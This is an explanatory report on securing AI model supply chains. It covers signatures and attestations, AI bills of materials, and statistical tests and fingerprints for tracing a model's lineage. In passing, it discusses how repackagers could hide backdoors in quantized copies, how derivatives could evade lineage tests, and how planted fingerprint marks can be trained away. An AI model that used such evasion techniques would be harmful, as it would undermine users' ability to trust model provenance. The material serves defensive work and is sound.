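A signature shows who vouched for a set of bytes. An attestation adds a signed statement about them, such as which data and code produced a model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three kinds of claim. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, a provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim might give its score on a test. Each claim identifies its signer, so users can decide whether to believe that signer and know whom to stop trusting if the claim turns out to be false.

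Software developers already make provenance claims about how a program was built from its source code. Under SLSA, a framework for software supply-chain security, the record identifies the builder and includes the build instructions, parameters, environment and hashes of dependencies, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Google (2023) proposed using SLSA and Sigstore for machine-learning models too. Meiklejohn and colleagues treat training as the build, the training program as the source code, and the data as one of the dependencies.

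The modifier's attestation could then list the hashes of the base model, the training program and the file of questions and answers about medicines, along with settings such as the step size. If the app later gave a wrong dose, the engineers would know which data file to examine and could tell whether the modifier had replaced it since. In September 2025, CoSAI still listed signed provenance attestations as a feature planned for future releases of the OpenSSF program. A publisher can already sign a model card along with the other files, which proves who published the card but not that it is accurate.

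With ordinary software, outsiders can often check a build record by repeating the build. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96% of Debian Linux packages were byte-for-byte identical when rebuilt in the project's continuous tests. Almost nobody can do this with a foundation model, because the training data is usually private and a second training run would cost about as much as the first.

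Even someone with the data and the money to retrain a model would probably get different weights. Computers round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first. Graphics processors split large sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. Each training step starts from the results of the last, so these differences carry forward.

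Liu and Tsai found this kind of problem in a much smaller job that involved no training. Some quantizing programs use a file of statistics, collected by running the model on sample text, to tell which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai recomputed one such file from the same model and the same text. None of the 186 sets of values matched the published ones exactly, though the typical difference was about 0.005%. When they quantized the model with their own file, 141 of its 335 tables of weights came out different.

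Cryptographers have designed proofs that a particular training process produced a model, so a verifier would not need to repeat the training. Some require the trainer to show the verifier all the data. Others keep the data secret, but Meiklejohn and colleagues found none that had scaled to large models at a reasonable cost.

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a more modest approach, in which the developer computes a single hash from a list of all the training records and publishes the hash. The developer can later prove that a given record was or wasn't on the list without revealing the others. In their tests, making the list took 96 seconds for 100 million records, and each proof took tens of microseconds. A developer could use this to answer a publisher who suspects that its books are in the data. But the proof covers only the list, and the researchers acknowledge that a dishonest developer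 can train on a book and leave it off.

### What special hardware adds

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. When a program starts there, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. If it is a training program that hashes its inputs and outputs, the chip can sign those hashes too. Verifiers then don't have to take the developer's word for which program ran on which files, but they do have to trust the manufacturer and have somebody review the program. The signed hashes also don't show whether the medical data was correct.

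*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records covering, in order, a model's training data, its weights, its quantization (an optional record), its deployment on a server, and every answer it gives. Each record contains the hash of the one before. The proposal, dated 31 March 2026, is an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF hasn't endorsed this one.

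The last two records would be the most useful to API customers, who can't see the weights. Every answer would come with the hash of the model that supposedly produced it, so a customer could notice if the model changed while its name stayed the same. A dishonest host could sign the old hash while running a cheaper model, so the deployment record has a field for evidence from the chip. The draft has no such field for training. In its sample record of the training data, the signer states that all of it is licensed and that screening found no poisoned documents, and the reader has to trust the signer on both.

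*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), another individual draft, describes a similar signed receipt for answers from protected hardware. The draft treats the receipt as evidence that a verifier still has to assess along with the chip's own attestation.

### Who signs and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Its picture of the catalogue's "Signed" badge shows a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature lets users check that they have the files NVIDIA published, but they have to trust NVIDIA that these are Meta's. NVIDIA also tells users to download the certificate from NGC itself. An attacker who broke into NGC might be able to replace both the model and the certificate, so it is safer to keep a copy of the certificate from an earlier download.

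OpenSSF's *Case Study* (July 2025) described a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub. Publishers upload their models as usual, and the hub automatically signs each one with the uploader's Kaggle identity. This would spare publishers most of the work of signing.

Some companies sign their own models on Hugging Face. IBM began with Granite 4.0, which came out on 2 October 2025 according to *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025). On 30 October, Cohere announced signatures for all the Command models it hosts on Hugging Face in *Securing AI supply chains* (2025). IBM still calls model signing experimental in its instructions.

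The hub's built-in option is older and signs changes to a repository rather than a model. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains how to create a key, upload its public half to an account and set up software to use it. Changes signed with that key get a "Verified" badge. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found fewer than 2% of the hub's models used this option. There seems to be no newer count, and none that covers the OpenSSF format, so the share of the hub's 3 million models with a usable signature in late 2026 is unknown.

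Even less is known about how many users check signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers sign models but that checking the signatures at download is still a manual step. One exception is a tool from the Sigstore project for Kubernetes, a system that many companies use to run software on groups of servers. The tool, which Red Hat also ships, adds a signature check to the applications that an administrator has marked. Without an automatic check like this, users probably don't check most signatures.

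### The case for signing

In a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that users currently have to take a publisher's claims at face value, and that attackers already exploit this. For example, a researcher in 2023 found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let anyone upload files under other people's names. Meiklejohn and colleagues conclude that hubs should at least make tampering detectable, since they can't prevent every theft or deception.

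They think the most reasonable opposing view is that other problems are more urgent, that the tools are still changing too fast, and that any solution would add too much overhead. Their timings answer the overhead objection fairly well. On the changing tools, they argue that hubs can handle signing, so training frameworks don't have to change.

Whether signing is urgent depends on the attack. The malicious uploads of 2026 mostly came from the attackers' own accounts, so a signature would at best have shown careful users that they didn't know the publisher. Signing would help much more against someone who replaces files in an account that users trust, such as an intruder like the one at Hugging Face in July or a thief with a stolen token.

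CoSAI describes three levels of signing. At the first, a publisher signs its files. At the second, the signatures form a chain: the repackager's signature would refer to the modifier's, which would refer to the developer's. At the third, signed, machine-readable records also describe the training process and the model's properties, so a company can automatically reject, for example, any model trained on untrusted data. The signatures that NVIDIA, IBM and Cohere have announced appear to be at the first level.

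The CoSAI paper overstates the benefit of signing when it claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature may help a developer show that someone else altered a file, but if nobody did, the signature proves that the developer released the faulty version.

### Keys, logins and stolen accounts

Signatures have failed before because managing keys takes work. PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, stopped supporting one kind of signature in 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that few package authors had used it and that many of the signatures could not be verified, in some cases because the public key was missing.

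Sigstore removes the long-lived key, but an attacker who takes over the publisher's login can still sign as the publisher. If the hub automatically signs every upload from an account, an attacker would probably need only a stolen access token to get the victim's signature on a malicious model. An intruder in the hub's identity system might be able to sign as anyone. An owner who monitored the public log would still see these signatures. Publishers are better protected if they sign on their own machines with a login unrelated to the hub, but this takes more work. IBM used Sigstore for Granite models up to 4.2 and conventional certificates from 5.0, so it presumably has to protect a long-lived key again.

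### Quantized copies

A signature on the original weights can't be used to verify a 4-bit copy, because quantization changes nearly every byte. Whoever repackages the model can sign the copy, but that signature only shows who published it, not whether they added a backdoor.

To confirm that a quantized copy came from the original model, someone has to quantize the original again and get exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most popular GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found that none recorded everything needed to do this. Of these, 148 lacked only a record of the software and settings used to make the copy.

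One such setting affects whether a computer calculating $a \cdot b + c$ rounds only at the end or also after the multiplication. The two results sometimes differ slightly, which can lead the quantizing program to choose a different scale for a whole block of weights. Model cards also tend to give only a general name for the quantization method, even when the publisher has stored some tables at higher precision.

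Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four repositories. Using only the information on the model cards, they recreated one. When they also matched the rounding and the precision of each table, they recreated seven of the eight exactly on an ordinary Intel-type processor. In their tests, turning off combined rounding made two different kinds of computer produce the same file, with no measurable loss of quality. Repackagers could therefore make their copies checkable with little effort by publishing the settings and the statistics file and signing hashes of everything they used.

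Sharif's draft takes a looser approach to quantized copies. Its record lists how far each layer of the copy departs from the original, and verifiers reject copies with unusually large errors. Liu and Tsai warn that an attacker can stay under such a limit by making small changes in well-chosen places. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that a deployment may combine models, adapters and prompt templates while it is running. In such cases there may be no finished file to sign.

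### Signed models that do harm

In the medicine example, the app could still have given the wrong dose even if everyone had signed their files and the integrator had checked every signature. If the modifier's data contained bad examples, the resulting weights would be flawed, but the modifier's signature on those weights would still be valid. Repeating the quantization exactly would also reproduce the flaw.

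In an investigation, the signatures would let the engineers confirm they were testing the same files the modifier had released, and the modifier couldn't plausibly claim that someone had altered them after release.

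## Bills of materials for AI systems

Suppose the engineers trace the wrong dose to the modifier's training data. Other companies may have built the same weights into their own products, and somebody has to find those products. Makers of ordinary software face the same problem when a shared component is faulty, and many keep lists of each product's components for this purpose.

### What an inventory is for

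A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, the components inside those, and so on. To find which products are affected by the PyTorch loading flaw CVE-2025-32434, a company with fifty products and no inventory has to ask fifty teams which version they use. If it keeps an SBOM for each product, a program can check them all for the affected versions and list the products within seconds.

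The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations set out what a bill of materials should contain in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published on 29 July 2026. For each component, it should list the name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, a hash with its algorithm, and the links to other components. The hash and licence are new since the 2021 edition. An SBOM should cover every component, so that recipients who don't find a faulty component listed can conclude that the flaw doesn't affect them. If SBOM authors leave out required information, they should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it.

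These rules also apply to AI software, but they include no extra fields for models, and some of them fit models badly. SBOM authors may leave out files that are not code, such as weights, so an SBOM for the tablet app could list every library on the phone and omit the model. CISA also defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. Under this definition, an adapter's base model is a dependency, but the model from which a fully fine-tuned model was made is not, because the fine-tuned model runs without it. CISA recommends listing copied source code as a dependency, and an SBOM author could treat inherited weights the same way, but the document contains no instruction to do so.

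A match in a bill of materials is weaker evidence that a product is vulnerable when the component is a model, because derivatives of a flawed model don't always inherit the flaw. Searching these inventories therefore only identifies products to test.

### The G7 minimum elements

For fields specific to AI, CISA refers readers to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, in which it works with the cybersecurity agencies of Germany, Italy, France, Canada, the UK and Japan. On 12 May 2026 the group published a list of minimum elements for an AI SBOM, in collaboration with the European Commission. The group states that the elements are "not mandatory" and create no requirements, standards or legislation. ANSSI, the French agency, expects the list to change as the technology does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

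The list has 50 elements in seven clusters and is meant to supplement the general SBOM fields. The metadata cluster records who wrote the inventory, when, with which tool and in which format, along with the author's signature. Its dependency element is broader than CISA's because it also covers a component that is "largely derived from" another, so the inventory can link a fine-tuned model to its parent.

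The system cluster describes the whole product. For the tablet app, it would list the model and the other software, name the integrator as producer, and show how a user's question travels between the parts, including any outside API. It also has a field for the intended application, such as healthcare.

In the datasets cluster, authors describe the data used at any stage of a model's life, including testing. They should give each dataset's licence and hash, explain who collected the data and how, and state whether it contains personal, copyrighted or otherwise sensitive material. For synthetic data, they should also describe how it was made, so a modifier who trained on another model's answers can record that here.

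The other three clusters are short. The infrastructure cluster covers the software needed to run the system and a link to a hardware inventory, if there is one. The security properties cluster includes protections such as access controls and input filters, any certifications, the producer's security contact file, and a link to known vulnerabilities. The performance indicators are security test results and operating figures such as uptime. The group also considered a field for how autonomously a system acts, but left it out.

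### The fields for a model

The models cluster is the largest, with 13 elements. A search program would probably start with the identifier. Authors should give at least one identifier, and all of them if a model has several. Suitable identifiers include package URLs, which combine a source, a name and a version in one string, and commit hashes like those Hugging Face uses for revisions.

The hash can be of the weights, the model file or another file that belongs to the model. Authors who don't have the file, such as integrators who used a model through an API, should write that the hash is unknown.

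CISA's general list allows only one producer per component, but the G7 group allows several in the producer field and suggests including the companies involved in pre-training, post-training or fine-tuning. For the medicine model, those are the developer and the modifier. The group's examples don't include quantization, so it is unclear whether the repackager should be listed too.

Lineage is recorded in the model description, along with the model's capabilities, limitations and software dependencies, and has no separate field. The author should name any earlier model used for fine-tuning or distillation, and may add known derivatives. This is an odd place for lineage, because it connects a derivative to a flaw in its base model. A person can understand a sentence like "we started from an 8B Llama", but a search program may miss it or match it to the wrong Llama.

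Authors can document the licence by linking to its text or to the matching field in an SPDX or CycloneDX file. They should also specify which of the weights, architecture, data and training are open. Checking whether a repository contains the text of the licence named in its label is a separate problem.

Several elements can contain a link instead of the information itself. The training element, for example, can link to the model card, so an inventory can have every field filled in even if the card is nearly blank.

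### Parents in SPDX and CycloneDX

The G7 group does not specify a file format. CISA names two widely used ones, SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX (2024) is an open standard for bills of materials. Version 3.0 added profiles for AI and datasets and came out on 16 April 2024, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). ISO has a draft international standard based on SPDX. The industry body Ecma (2025) adopted CycloneDX 1.7 as a standard in December 2025.

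An SPDX 3.0 file is a graph in which the model, each dataset and each organisation are separate elements with their own identifiers, connected by labelled relationships. In the medicine example, a `trainedOn` relationship would link the modifier's model to the file of questions and answers, and a `descendantOf` relationship would link it to the base model. An earlier version of the SPDX vocabulary defines a descendant as something with the same lineage but a later date, such as a modified file. A program can start at the base model's identifier and follow the links to every descendant in its collection of records.

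SPDX doesn't require a record's author to link a model to its parent model or datasets. The conformance rules in its *AI* profile do require two licence entries for each model, the licence its maker declared and the licence the record's author concluded applies. ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a guide to the fields, lists a model's limitations and type as optional. The SPDX AI Working Group's site shows a minimal record for a sentiment classifier that includes the model's energy use and the number of passes through the training data, but doesn't identify the data.

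CycloneDX records a model's base model in the model's own entry. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* includes a sample record for a text-to-speech model. Its `pedigree` section lists ancestors, giving the base model's name, version and a link to its own record. A merged model could list two ancestors. The section can also list variants for cases "where the exact relation may not be known", according to erlef's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Pedigree*, the documentation for a software library that writes these files. The training dataset is a separate component that the model's entry refers to. An API model can be listed under services, which CycloneDX uses for external APIs. A service entry records an address, the login requirements and the direction of data flow.

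Either format can record the whole medicine chain. SPDX seems better suited to tracing a flaw from the base model to the models derived from it, and CycloneDX to tracing the history of one product. But neither `descendantOf` nor `ancestors` specifies whether the child is a fine-tune, a merge or a 4-bit copy, so whoever writes the bill of materials has to explain that in a note.

Both formats also leave out some security evidence. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compares its own list of AI security fields with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6, and finds that neither explicitly covers items such as the rules for loading a model or the results of probing it while it runs. Loading rules are especially important for models stored as pickle files, because loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code.

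### A record for the 4-bit copy

The table shows what the repackager in the medicine example could write about its copy. All names are invented, and the last column gives the repackager's reason for each entry.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Name | medmodel-q4 | Chose it |
| Identifier | The account, the name and the commit hash on the hub | Read it on the hub |
| Hash | SHA-256 of the 4-bit file | Computed it |
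| Parent | medmodel, at a specific revision | Downloaded it |
| Parent's base model | Base-8B, revision unknown | Modifier's model card |
| Producers | The modifier and the developer | Modifier's model card |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Label on the modifier's model card |
| Fine-tuning data | Questions and answers about medicines, hash unknown | Modifier's model card |
| Base model's training data | Unknown | Developer has not published it |
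| Limitations of this copy | Unknown | Has not tested it |

The repackager can vouch only for the first four entries. Anything taken from the modifier's card is secondhand. If the modifier named the wrong base model, the repackager's record contains the same mistake, with a newer date and perhaps a new signature.

Even with more effort, the repackager could not honestly complete the entry for the base model's training data or give a hash for fine-tuning data it has never seen. It could learn more about the copy's limitations by running tests, but it shouldn't simply copy the modifier's results.

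CISA's distinction between unknown and withheld information can also disappear as records pass along the supply chain. The modifier may know exactly what is in its data and keep it secret, but the repackager can only write "unknown". The integrator then can't tell that someone upstream has the information and could be asked for it.

Even so, this record would be enough to trace the wrong dose, because anyone searching for products based on the modifier's model would find the 4-bit copy.

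### How much publishers disclose

Most models on Hugging Face name neither a base model nor a training dataset. Jewitt and colleagues collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on the site on 8 August 2025 and found that 568,496 (29.6%) named a base model and 136,890 (7.1%) named a training dataset. Some of the blanks are legitimate, since a model trained from scratch has no base model. Many of the others are on models that hardly anyone uses.

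More popular models have better records. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a free program to produce a CycloneDX record for each of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The records included a licence for 73.1% of the models, a dataset for 39.4%, technical limitations for 16.7% and a safety risk assessment for 9.8%. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text.

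The program also scores each record out of 100. The score is

$$P \sum_i W_i f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of the fields in category $i$ that have an entry, $W_i$ is the category's weight, and $P$ is a deduction for missing important fields. The average was 54.3, which sounds about half complete. But 20 of the 100 points are for four fields, such as the format's name and a serial number, that describe the record rather than the model. The lowest score of all was 46.6, so the average record was less than eight points above the emptiest.

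Much of the information comes from model cards, which researchers introduced in 2019 so that developers would report what a model is for, how they tested it and where it fails. A program can miss what publishers write in prose. In this study the program found no statement of intended use in 97,940 records, and it seems very unlikely that no publisher wrote one. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program's limits may affect which fields appear. The figures for licences and datasets, which publishers can enter in labelled fields, are probably more reliable than those for topics they discuss in prose.

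### What publishers and users report

Metadata can show that a field is empty but not why it is empty. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use Hugging Face models in GitHub projects. They sent 697 invitations to publishers and 1,838 to users between 15 April and 15 May 2026. Some invitations went to a random sample and the rest to people active in the previous six months. About 7% of the invited publishers and 5% of the invited users responded.

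Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. The main obstacles were information scattered across several sites (54.0% of publishers and 42.1% of users) and base models that their creators had not documented (40.0% and 45.3%). About a third of publishers and a quarter of users also cited the lack of a standard format for lineage.

Publishers mostly blamed a lack of time for poor documentation. Nearly two thirds said deadlines always or often kept them from documenting a model fully, while about one in eight said the same of competitive concerns. 22% reported complete documentation for more than 80% of their models.

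Publishers and users also disagreed about where information belongs, giving significantly different answers for 16 of the 20 kinds of information in the survey, such as training settings and test results. Some of this disagreement may be due to wording. For example, 65% of publishers put test results in the README file, while the most common answer among users was the model card, which is the same file on Hugging Face.

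Neither publishers nor users were enthusiastic about formal inventories. When asked which measures people would resist, 60% of publishers and 34.7% of users chose compulsory use of the SPDX AI profile. No publisher chose tools that generate AI inventories as a helpful measure. One publisher compared tracking every data source and library to trying to "count every grain of sand on a beach". But users seem to object more to the paperwork than to the information, since one of the top three measures they wanted was for publishers to disclose a model's parents and training dependencies.

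The sample is small and includes only people who work on open projects and have public email addresses. Ajibode and colleagues note that companies with their own compliance rules may behave differently.

### Objections to AI inventories

Publishers fill in these fields themselves, and hardly anyone checks the answers. A program that converts a model card into CycloneDX structures these claims without adding evidence for them. Some newer tools do more than convert model cards. *AIGen* (2026) produces an SPDX record by combining data from the systems that developers use to manage training with text written by a language model. The data from those systems is fairly trustworthy, but the language model may fill a gap with something plausible and false. One user in the survey complained that most inventory tools produce "hallucinated or incomplete data". It is safer to have software record the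 inputs during training. Another tool, AIBoMGen, does this and signs the resulting record. This works for the modifier's own data but can't recover what the developer never disclosed about the base model.

Trade secrecy is a bigger obstacle for some fields than for others. A description of the training data may help a competitor or invite a lawsuit, while a hash of a published file reveals nothing new. The parent model's name is usually less sensitive than the training data but more sensitive than a hash. Disclosing it may embarrass a company that has advertised a fine-tuned model as its own work or distilled a commercial model whose terms forbid this. Publishers in the survey ranked competition last among their reasons for poor documentation, but people who already give their weights away are probably less secretive than most. Even in that survey, one user began their answer with "Not willing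 to reveal trade secrets, sorry" when asked how they would find products affected by a flawed parent model.

Another objection is that nobody will read the inventories. The G7 group concedes that an AI SBOM is not enough on its own and has to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners. In the survey, people who suspected a flaw in a parent model relied more on testing their own models than on tracing dependencies. Testing is necessary, but it only helps people who have heard about the flaw, and an inventory is mainly useful for finding affected users who haven't. European law requires the makers of many products to keep SBOMs, so more of these files will exist.

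The lack of shared identifiers is probably the biggest problem. The PyTorch search works because the inventory and the vulnerability database use the same package name and version numbers. A model's hub path changes whenever somebody repackages it, and its hash changes whenever somebody quantizes it. CISA acknowledges that even ordinary software has no universal system of identifiers yet. Under the G7 list, a bill of materials should link to the model's known vulnerabilities, but the link is only useful if somebody has recorded them.

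If such a record existed for a flaw in the base model, it would probably identify the developer's original release but none of the copies. A search program could find the tablet app only by following an unbroken series of parent entries from the 4-bit file to the modifier's model and on to the base, so one blank `base_model` field would end the search. If the program found the app, the integrator could publish a notice in VEX, a machine-readable format for telling customers whether a flaw affects a product. The integrator's engineers would have to test the 4-bit copy before writing "not affected".

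## Identifying a model when the records are missing

Most models on Hugging Face don't name a base model, so the engineers tracing the wrong dose may have to work out their model's ancestry from its weights. If they suspect a particular parent, they can compare its weights with those of their own model. An integrator who uses an API has no weights to compare, and wants to know whether the host is running the model it advertises. Statistical tests exist for both problems, but they give degrees of evidence rather than the yes or no of a hash comparison.

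### Testing whether two sets of weights are related

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of the null hypothesis that two models began training from separately chosen random weights, whatever data they then learned from. Under this hypothesis, the two sets of weights are statistically independent, written $\theta_1 \perp \theta_2$. The test measures how unlikely the models' similarity would be if the hypothesis were true.

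The method works because a language model's hidden units have no natural order. These units are intermediate values that the model calculates in each layer, and each has its own weights. Swapping unit 5 with unit 9, along with their weights, doesn't change the model's answers. The random starting weights determine which unit ends up in which role, so two separately trained models are unlikely to have similar units in the same positions. A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's units in their original positions, and fine-tuning mostly keeps them there.

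To get a p-value, the tester computes a similarity score for the two models, then shuffles the units of one model at random $T$ times and recomputes the score each time. If $k$ of the shuffled copies score at least as high as the original, the p-value is $(k+1)/(T+1)$. For unrelated models, the original order is one more random order, so a p-value of 0.01 or less occurs about 1% of the time.

Suppose a tiny base model has four hidden units with one weight each, and there are two suspects.

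| Unit | Base | Suspect A | Suspect B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| 4 | −0.8 | −0.7 | 0.1 |

The squared differences from the base add up to 0.04 for A and 3.02 for B. Four units have only 24 possible orders, so the tester can try them all instead of sampling. For A, the next closest order gives a sum of 0.20, so only the original order is this close, and the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. For B, 15 of the 24 orders are at least as close as the original, so the p-value is 0.63. With ten units, a match like A's would have a p-value of one in 3.6 million. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 such units in each of its 32 blocks.

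Shuffling a model that size is slow, and 99 shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.01. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a shortcut. They pair each unit with a similar one in the other model and calculate how well the positions agree, using Spearman's rank correlation

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference in position between the two units in a pair and $h$ is the number of units. A standard formula turns $r$ into a p-value for each block, and Fisher's method combines the blocks by adding the logarithms of their p-values.

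They tried this on 21 models of the same design, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs got extremely small p-values, even those with Llemma, a mathematics model built by further training a Llama 2 derivative, which had seen 750 billion more tokens than Llama 2 in total. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random weights and found that similar training alone did not trigger the test.

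Someone can hide a derivative from this version by shuffling the model's units before release. To handle this, the researchers match the units twice, using two different sets of values from the same layer, and check whether the matchings agree. A shuffle that keeps the model working should move both sets in the same way, so the matchings still agree. This method doesn't give exact p-values, but its results behaved like p-values on 141 unrelated pairs. It also identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

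A low p-value doesn't show which model came first, or whether both derive from a third. The null hypothesis concerns only the starting weights, so a distilled student model trained from its own random weights counts as independent of its teacher.

### Scanning a hub and taking merges apart

Comparing full sets of weights takes a lot of downloading. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads 100 to 300 megabytes from fixed positions in a 7-billion-weight model, instead of about 15 gigabytes, and compares the sample with 37 known base models. This takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection. In a test on 15 real models and 8 candidate bases, the tool found the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find, with no false alarms among 107 unrelated pairs. With only 107 pairs, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%.

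The tool also reads GGUF files, after converting the stored numbers back to approximate weights. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 to its original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. So the engineers in the medicine example could probably confirm that the repackager's file came from the modifier's model, even if the model card were blank.

Merges are harder to identify because they have several parents, but a merge's weights are roughly a weighted average of its parents' weights. Suppose a weight is 0.10 in the shared base model, 0.14 in one parent, 0.10 in the other and 0.13 in the merge. The first parent's share is then 0.03/0.04, or 75%. The tool fits the shares to about half a million sampled weights at once. For one merge with a published recipe, it recovered the shares to within 0.011. The method works only if the tester's list of candidates includes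 the right parents.

### Fingerprints from activations and answers

A fingerprint is a set of measurements that stays similar when someone modifies a model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, take theirs from a model's activations, the values it computes internally while reading a text. They run the same 200 or so texts through two models and record the activations at one layer. For each model, they make a table of how similar every text's activations are to every other text's. Then they compare the two tables, using a score called centered kernel alignment:

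$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,X)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Y)}}.$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the two sets of activations, and HSIC measures how much the entries of the two tables vary together. A score of 1 means the tables have the same pattern. The number and order of hidden units don't matter, because each table has one row and one column per text.

The average score was 0.96 for derivatives of Llama 2 7B and 0.24 for unrelated models. The next table compares REEF with a plain cosine similarity of all the weights.

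| Change to Llama 2 7B | Cosine of the weights | REEF |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 370 million tokens | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuning on 1.8 billion tokens | 0.025 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuning on 700 billion tokens (Llemma) | 0.010 | 0.996 |
| Pruning (removing weights) to 1.3 billion | 0.000 | 0.937 |
| Shuffling the hidden units | 0.000 | 1.000 |

Zhu and colleagues detected Llemma from its weights alone, so evidence of a model's origin can survive heavy fine-tuning even though the crude cosine comparison misses it. REEF also gave similarity scores of 0.94 or more between a merged model and each of its three parents. The results are less clear for FuseLLM, whose developers trained Llama 2 to imitate the output probabilities of two other models. Those two scored 0.67 and 0.62, well above most unrelated models but well below ordinary derivatives. The main results are similarity scores rather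 than error rates, so users have to choose their own threshold.

Both methods need the weights, but *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses only a model's answers. The researchers send the model 600 prompts, convert each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and compress the result into one short vector. A classifier then compares two models' vectors to predict whether the models are related. They extracted vectors from 305 models, and trained and tested the classifier on 83 pairs documented as related and 83 random pairs. It was right 92% of the time and found 96% of the related pairs, but about 10% of the pairs it reported as related were not related according to the records.

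The researchers suggest that some of those pairs may have undocumented connections. Even so, half of the pairs in this test were related, and hardly any are on a real hub. If one pair in a hundred were related, the same error rates would produce about eleven false matches for every real one. An earlier test based on outputs had a lower rate of false matches. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) ran it on other models, where it found 146 of 160 related pairs and falsely matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

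### Which of two related models came first

In a dispute between two companies, each may accuse the other of copying. Similarity scores can't settle this, because they are the same whichever model was copied. Li and colleagues add a third model, which they call a witness, from the same family and compare the directions in which the weights have moved.

Suppose a parent has just two weights, both 0. One fine-tuned child moves to (1, 0) and another to (0, 1). Seen from the parent, the children lie at right angles, and the cosine between the two directions is 0. Seen from the first child, the parent lies at (−1, 0) and the other child at (−1, 1). These directions are closer together, with a cosine of 0.71. The rule is to pick as parent the model from which the other two appear further apart. It works as long as

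$$\rho < \frac{\lambda}{2},$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two children's updates and $\lambda$ is the size of the child's update divided by that of the witness. Fine-tuning for different purposes usually moves a model in nearly unrelated directions, so $\rho$ tends to be tiny.

On 176 models from 16 families, the rule got the direction right in 95.3% of cases with one witness and 99.4% when the researchers averaged over all witnesses. A variant that looks only at the main directions of change identified the original base model in all 16 families. With all witnesses, the method got every direction right after the researchers rounded the weights to 8 bits. It usually placed merges of two siblings after their shared base, but it can't identify a merge's parents. Severe pruning of all the descendants weakened the method.

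The tester must already know that the models belong to one family, and needs at least one related model besides the two in dispute. The researchers checked the method's results against Hugging Face's own records, which may contain mistakes, and didn't test it on models whose weights someone had altered to make the method fail.

### Marks planted in advance, and distillation

A developer can also mark a model before release, usually by training it to give a particular odd answer to a secret prompt. The developer can later send the prompt to a suspect model and check for that answer. Unlike the weight tests, this works through an API. The mark in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) survived quantization, and most of the marked models kept it after fine-tuning on two ordinary datasets. *FPEdit* (2025) reports that its mark still worked 99% to 100% of the time when the marked model made up at least 80%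 of a merge, but only 58% of the time at 70%.

Such marks can't help with models that are already public. A secret prompt is hard to reuse, because revealing it to prove ownership lets others filter it out or train it away. Someone who copies a model can also add their own mark and claim to own it. The developer's claim is stronger if they published a hash of the secret prompt and answer before releasing the model.

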